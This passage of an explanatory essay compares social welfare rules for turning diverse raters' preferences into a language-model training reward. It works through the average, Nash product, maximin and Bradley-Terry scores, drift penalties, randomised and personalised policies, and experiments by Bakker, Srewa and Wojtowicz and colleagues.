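| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.6, 0.5, −0.6 | 52% | 43% | 5% | −0.45 |
| Kolm–Pollak, γ = 1 | 0.18, 0.50, −2.11 | 34% | 65% | 0.4% | −0.03 |
| Nash product (mean logarithm, zero point −3) | 1.248, 1.253, −∞ | 50% | 50% | 0% | −0.25 |
| Minimum | −1, 0.5, −3 | 5% | 95% | 0.1% | 0.43 |
| Bradley-Terry scores | 0, −1.33, −0.89 | 81% | 6% | 14% | −1.19 |
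| Median | 1, 0.5, 1 | 42% | 16% | 42% | −1.61 |

Averaging the ten raters' labels and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to their pairwise choices both rank A first, but the resulting policies differ enough for users to notice. The policy trained on the average produces B 43% of the time, compared with only 6% for the policy trained on the Bradley-Terry scores. The Bradley-Terry policy produces C, which four of the ten raters called unhelpful and harmful, 14% of the time, and it leaves raters 9 and 10 slightly worse off than before training.

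The policy formula needs a number, so the developer has to go back to a score table, and the median loses its main advantage. The tie-break that put A ahead of C also disappears, because both have a median score of 1.

### Why one β doesn't suit every rule

The order of the responses in each row is more informative than the exact percentages, because the rules produce rewards on different scales and β is measured in units of reward. For example, the mean logarithm, the geometric mean and the Nash product all rank responses in the same order. With the mean logarithm as the reward, A and B are almost equally likely, and with the geometric mean the policy gives A 49% of the time and B 51%. With the product itself, the rewards are 262,144 for A and 275,855 for B, a gap so large that the policy gives B every time.

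One way to compare the rules more fairly is to choose β separately for each, so that all the policies diverge equally from the reference policy. In the table, the average's policy has a divergence of 0.25, while the minimum's has 0.90. Raising β to about 1.7 for the minimum lowers its divergence to 0.25, and the policy then gives A 27%, B 65% and C 8%. B is still the most likely response, but users now see C more often than under the average, although both rules rank it last. For the Bradley-Terry scores, a β of about 0.76 produces the same divergence and gives A 67%, B 12% and C 21%.

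### Judging the whole policy

All these policies come from scoring each response first and then training on the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward with desirable properties need not lead to a policy that has them. The alternative is to apply the rule to what each rater can expect from the policy,

U(i) = Σ p(y) u(i, y).

For the average, the two approaches agree, since it makes no difference whether one averages over raters or over responses first. For the Nash product, they can disagree. Take the zero point at −3 and no drift penalty. Scored one response at a time, B wins, so the policy always gives B. Now let the policy give A with probability a and B otherwise. Raters 1 to 8 then gain 3.5 + 0.5a and raters 9 and 10 gain 3.5 − 1.5a, so the rule maximises

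8 log(3.5 + 0.5a) + 2 log(3.5 − 1.5a).

This is highest when a is 7/15, so the best policy gives A 47% of the time and B 53%. Maximin still gives B every time, because any chance of A lowers the expected score of raters 9 and 10.

With a drift penalty, the exact solution keeps its form, but the reward becomes a weighted sum. If W is the group's welfare according to some smooth rule, the best policy satisfies

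p(y) = q(y) exp(Σ w(i) u(i, y) / β) / Z,

where w(i) is the rate at which W rises with U(i). For the average, every weight is 1/n. For the mean logarithm, a rater's weight is 1/n divided by that rater's gain, so people count for more when the policy serves them badly. The weights depend on the policy and the policy on the weights, which means that an algorithm has to find both together. In the 47–53 mixture, raters 9 and 10 count 3.73/2.8 times as much as the others, or one third more. That is exactly the increase that erased A's lead under the average.

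### Two groups with opposed favourites

The rules differ most when there is no compromise response. Suppose 70% of users want answer X and 30% want answer Y. Each person gets a utility of 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other answer, and there is no drift penalty. Let x be the probability that the policy gives answer X.

- The average is 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1.
- The product is highest where 0.7 log x + 0.3 log(1 − x) is, at x = 0.7.
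- Maximin looks at the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is highest at x = 0.5.

| Rule | Gives X | Gives Y | Users who get their favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Nash product | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Maximin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) study this kind of problem in *Fair mixing*, where each person either likes or dislikes each option. They observe that the utilitarian rule ignores minorities, while the egalitarian rule, maximin, treats people who agree as if they were one person. Maximin would split the answers equally even if the groups were 99% and 1%, and most members of either group could stay away without changing the result. Maximizing the product gives each group a share in proportion to its size.

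That proportional share also makes the result stable. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses a standard called the core. A policy is in the core if no group, by assigning its proportional share of the probability as it likes, could make some of its members better off and none worse off. Here the minority can guarantee itself 0.3 and the majority 0.7, so only the 70–30 mixture is in the core. The minority would object to the policy that maximises the average, and the majority would object to the maximin policy. In a small simulation of text generation, Blair and Larson found that groups could gain more by leaving the utilitarian policy as preferences became more polarised, but could never gain by leaving the policy that maximised the product.

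The 70–30 result depends on where the zero point is set. If people value their less preferred answer at 0.25 and their favourite at 1.25, the policy that maximises the product gives X 80% of the time. If those values are 0.75 and 1.75, it gives X every time, as does the policy that maximises the average.

Scoring the answers one at a time would not produce these mixtures. X and Y both have a minimum of 0 and a product of 0, so each rule scores them equally. A policy trained with the minimum as its reward would keep the reference policy's proportions of X and Y, even if those were 95 to 5.

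A drift penalty can also make averaging look fairer than it is. With equal reference probabilities and a β of 0.5, the policy trained on the average reward produces X 69% of the time, which is almost the proportional share. This is due to the penalty, and lowering β to 0.1 raises the figure to 98%.

Aziz and colleagues show that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under the product rule. In an alternative they describe, each person controls an equal share of the probability and gives it to whichever of the options they like has the most support from others. This alternative also produces a 70–30 split here, and nobody gains by misreporting, but in larger problems it can choose a mixture when another would be better for everyone.

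### Whether a random answer is fair

Someone in the minority who asks only one question has a 30% chance of getting the answer they want and a 70% chance of getting no benefit from a policy that is supposed to be fair to them. Aziz and colleagues consider picking a single option unfair on its face, but many of their examples involve dividing time or money, such as a club that varies its meeting times so that every member can attend some of them. They think mixtures suit frequent decisions with low stakes. For rare decisions with high stakes, they say a lottery is usually seen as second best.

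A chatbot makes both kinds of decision. A person who asks for recipes every day will get roughly their share of good answers over a few months, because the mixture spreads them out over time. A person who asks once whether to go to hospital gets one answer, and if it is bad, having had a chance of a better one is little comfort. Diamond's argument for tossing a coin to allocate a kidney applies best when the claims are equal and nothing can be divided. In the hospital case, one answer may also be wrong, and its popularity is no reason to give it some of the time.

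A single response can often set out two views, or give a short answer followed by a long one. Suppose such a response is worth 0.6 to everybody. It beats the 70–30 lottery under the product, since the lottery's geometric mean is 0.54, and it beats the 50–50 lottery under maximin. Under the average, it still loses to always giving X. Blair and Larson switch from the product to maximin when they need one statement for a group instead of a lottery, reasoning that everyone should find a consensus statement agreeable.

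A lottery also depends on how the developer samples from the model. If the developer sets the model to always give its most probable response, the 70–30 policy gives everyone the majority's answer.

### Different answers for different people

The product's lottery gives only 58% of users their favourite because it is the same whoever is asking. If the developer knows who is asking, everyone can have their favourite. In the main example, giving A to raters 1 to 8 and B to raters 9 and 10 produces an average of 0.9 and a minimum of 0.5. This scores higher under the average, the product and leximin than any policy that treats the ten alike, so the developer no longer has to choose between A and B.

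Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a way to learn such a policy when a service knows which groups its users belong to. The main difficulty is that the groups may overlap. Someone who is both a parent and a coffee expert can get only one answer, and with ten groups there could be about 1,000 combinations to train for. Their algorithm keeps one set of response probabilities for each group and answers each user from a weighted mixture of the sets for that user's groups. It adjusts the sets and the weights after each comparison.

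The measure of success is distortion within each group, which compares the policy with the best single lottery for that group. With enough comparisons, no group's distortion exceeds K, the limit that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. No lower limit is possible in the worst case, because group membership may be unrelated to what people want. But if the members of a group share a favourite response, and the limit on drift allows the policy to give it every time, that group's distortion approaches 1.

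Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated choice per person as training data. They looked at six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. In each run they recorded the distortion of the worst-served group, which averaged 1.08 for the new method and 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the worst-served group got about 93% of its benchmark instead of 78%. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so most of the gain over Nash learning came from avoiding a policy that suited the population on average but made several groups worse off. In a second study, a language model played 16 characters and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The corresponding figures were 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for Nash learning. Random answers did much worse, at 1.74, partly because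 two of the six were false.

Like MaxMin-RLHF, this approach still pools everyone within a group, so a small minority inside each group can still get the useless answer.

Some decisions also have one outcome for everybody. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems whose choices affect more than one person, such as those that allocate kidneys or distribute donated food. Personalisation cannot give the same kidney to two patients. A milder version of this problem arises with chatbots whenever one user's answer affects someone else, so what a model should refuse regardless of who asks is also a shared decision. If raters 7 and 8 object to C because it would help its readers hurt other people, giving C only to the six who like it does not address their objection.

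### Welfare as a linear problem

For shared decisions, a developer has to find one set of model parameters that does well under the chosen rule. This looks hard because welfare is not a linear function of the parameters. A model with parameters halfway between those of two other models need not behave like an equal mixture of the two. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that describing a model by its effects removes this difficulty.

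In their set-up, the model repeatedly chooses between two options. Each option has a list of features, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, with their own weights v(i). The model has weights m of its own. If d is the difference between the two options' features, it picks the first option with probability σ(m · d), where σ is the logistic function. The model's impact is

ψ = average over decisions of d × (σ(m · d) − ½).

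The impact, ψ, is how much of each feature the model delivers, on average, beyond what a coin toss would. Person i's welfare relative to a coin toss is v(i) · ψ, so it is linear in the impact.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' main theorem is that the possible impacts form a convex set, which they call the impact space. This means that a single set of parameters can produce any mixture of two possible impacts, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Maximising any weighted sum of people's welfare is then a linear problem over a convex set, and standard methods can solve it.

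In the 70–30 case, there is one decision with d = 1, the majority's weight is 1 and the minority's is −1, so the impact space is just the numbers between −½ and ½. The average is highest at ½, which the model approaches as m grows. Under maximin, the impact is 0, so m is 0 and the model gives X half the time. Drawing a person at random and following their wishes gives an expected impact of 0.7 × ½ − 0.3 × ½ = 0.2. A single model with m = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, has the same impact and gives X 70% of the time.

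The Bradley-Terry model would also learn that value of m from the pooled choices if everyone always chose their favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that, if training and use involve the same mix of decisions, a model fitted to pooled choices has the same impact as one that samples a labeller for each decision and copies their choice. This applies to a model that chooses with the fitted probabilities, as the policy does when β is 1 and the reference probabilities are equal. A weaker drift penalty raises the probability of X to 84% at a β of 0.5 and more than 99.9% at 0.1.

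Labellers have no reason to lie if the policy copies one of them at random, but this rule can lose almost all of the attainable welfare. The worst case is when a majority with a mild preference disagrees with a small group that has a strong one, as in the Pell Grant example.

Linearity also makes it easy to protect individuals. A developer can set a floor for each person's welfare, and each floor adds one linear constraint. The solution still maximizes a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight for exactly the people who would otherwise fall below their floor. Maximin is the special case in which everyone has the same floor, set as high as possible.

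The theorem assumes that utilities are linear in a fixed list of features. If the list leaves out something people care about, the guarantees don't cover it. Developers also need to know roughly which decisions the model will face.

### Experiments that compare the rules

Few experiments change only the rule. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports an early one. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to write statements that small groups of people in Britain could agree on. Each participant first wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model wrote 16 candidate statements, and a reward model predicted how far each participant would agree with each one. A social welfare function then used these predictions to pick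 the winning statement. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that agreement was cardinal and comparable between participants.

One study used the average, the product and the minimum to pick statements, then had people rate the statements each rule picked. No rule reliably picked the highest-scoring statements, even on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only difference distinguishable from chance was that statements picked by the average scored higher on minimum agreement than those picked by the minimum, the opposite of what the minimum rule is meant to achieve.

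This doesn't show that the rules are equivalent. Bakker and colleagues suggest that picking by the average already raised the agreement of the least satisfied person, which left little room for the other rules to improve it. Prediction errors may also have contributed. If four people agree equally with a statement and the errors in their predicted scores are independent and normally distributed, the lowest prediction varies about 40% more than the average. Using the predictions seemed to help. On questions that divided a group, everyone agreed with the statement picked by the average 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% when the predictions weren't used to pick it.

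In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained three small models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on survey questions with fixed answer options. The models either predicted how people would spread their answers over the options or ranked the options. Each group, such as a country or an American demographic group, gave a higher reward the closer the model came to that group's answers. To train the models, Srewa and colleagues combined these rewards by the average, by the minimum, or by an adaptive rule that keeps a running record of each group's rewards and gives more weight to groups with lower records. A group whose record is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

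Training on the minimum did not reliably raise the minimum. On the international survey, the adaptive rule gave the worst-served group a better result than the minimum did, for all three models and both tasks. On one American ranking task, the minimum gave that group a slightly better result (0.294 against 0.285), but average alignment fell from 0.499 to 0.434. Srewa and colleagues point out that the minimum uses only one group's reward at a time and discards the information in the others. Compared with the average, the adaptive rule improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28%.

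Part of that improvement may come from the scale of the reward. If every group's reward rises by 0.1, the average and the minimum also rise by 0.1, but the adaptive reward rises by much less, and even less with more groups. The same β therefore keeps the adaptive policy closer to its starting point. The experiment also used another model's predictions as the groups' answers, so it is better evidence of which rule trains well than of which rule would satisfy people.

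Wojtowicz and colleagues compared rules using the preferences of 2,387 people who had chosen between language-model responses. They estimated each person's weights on 15 features and calculated everyone's welfare under different policies, without training a language model. Some people did worse under the utilitarian policy than if the model had chosen between responses at random, as did some under the policy fitted to pooled choices and the one that copied a random person. Welfare floors removed the worst losses, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, and most of the decline came from protecting a small number of people.

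These figures may be inaccurate for people who choose erratically, because Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, and this method understates how much such people have at stake.
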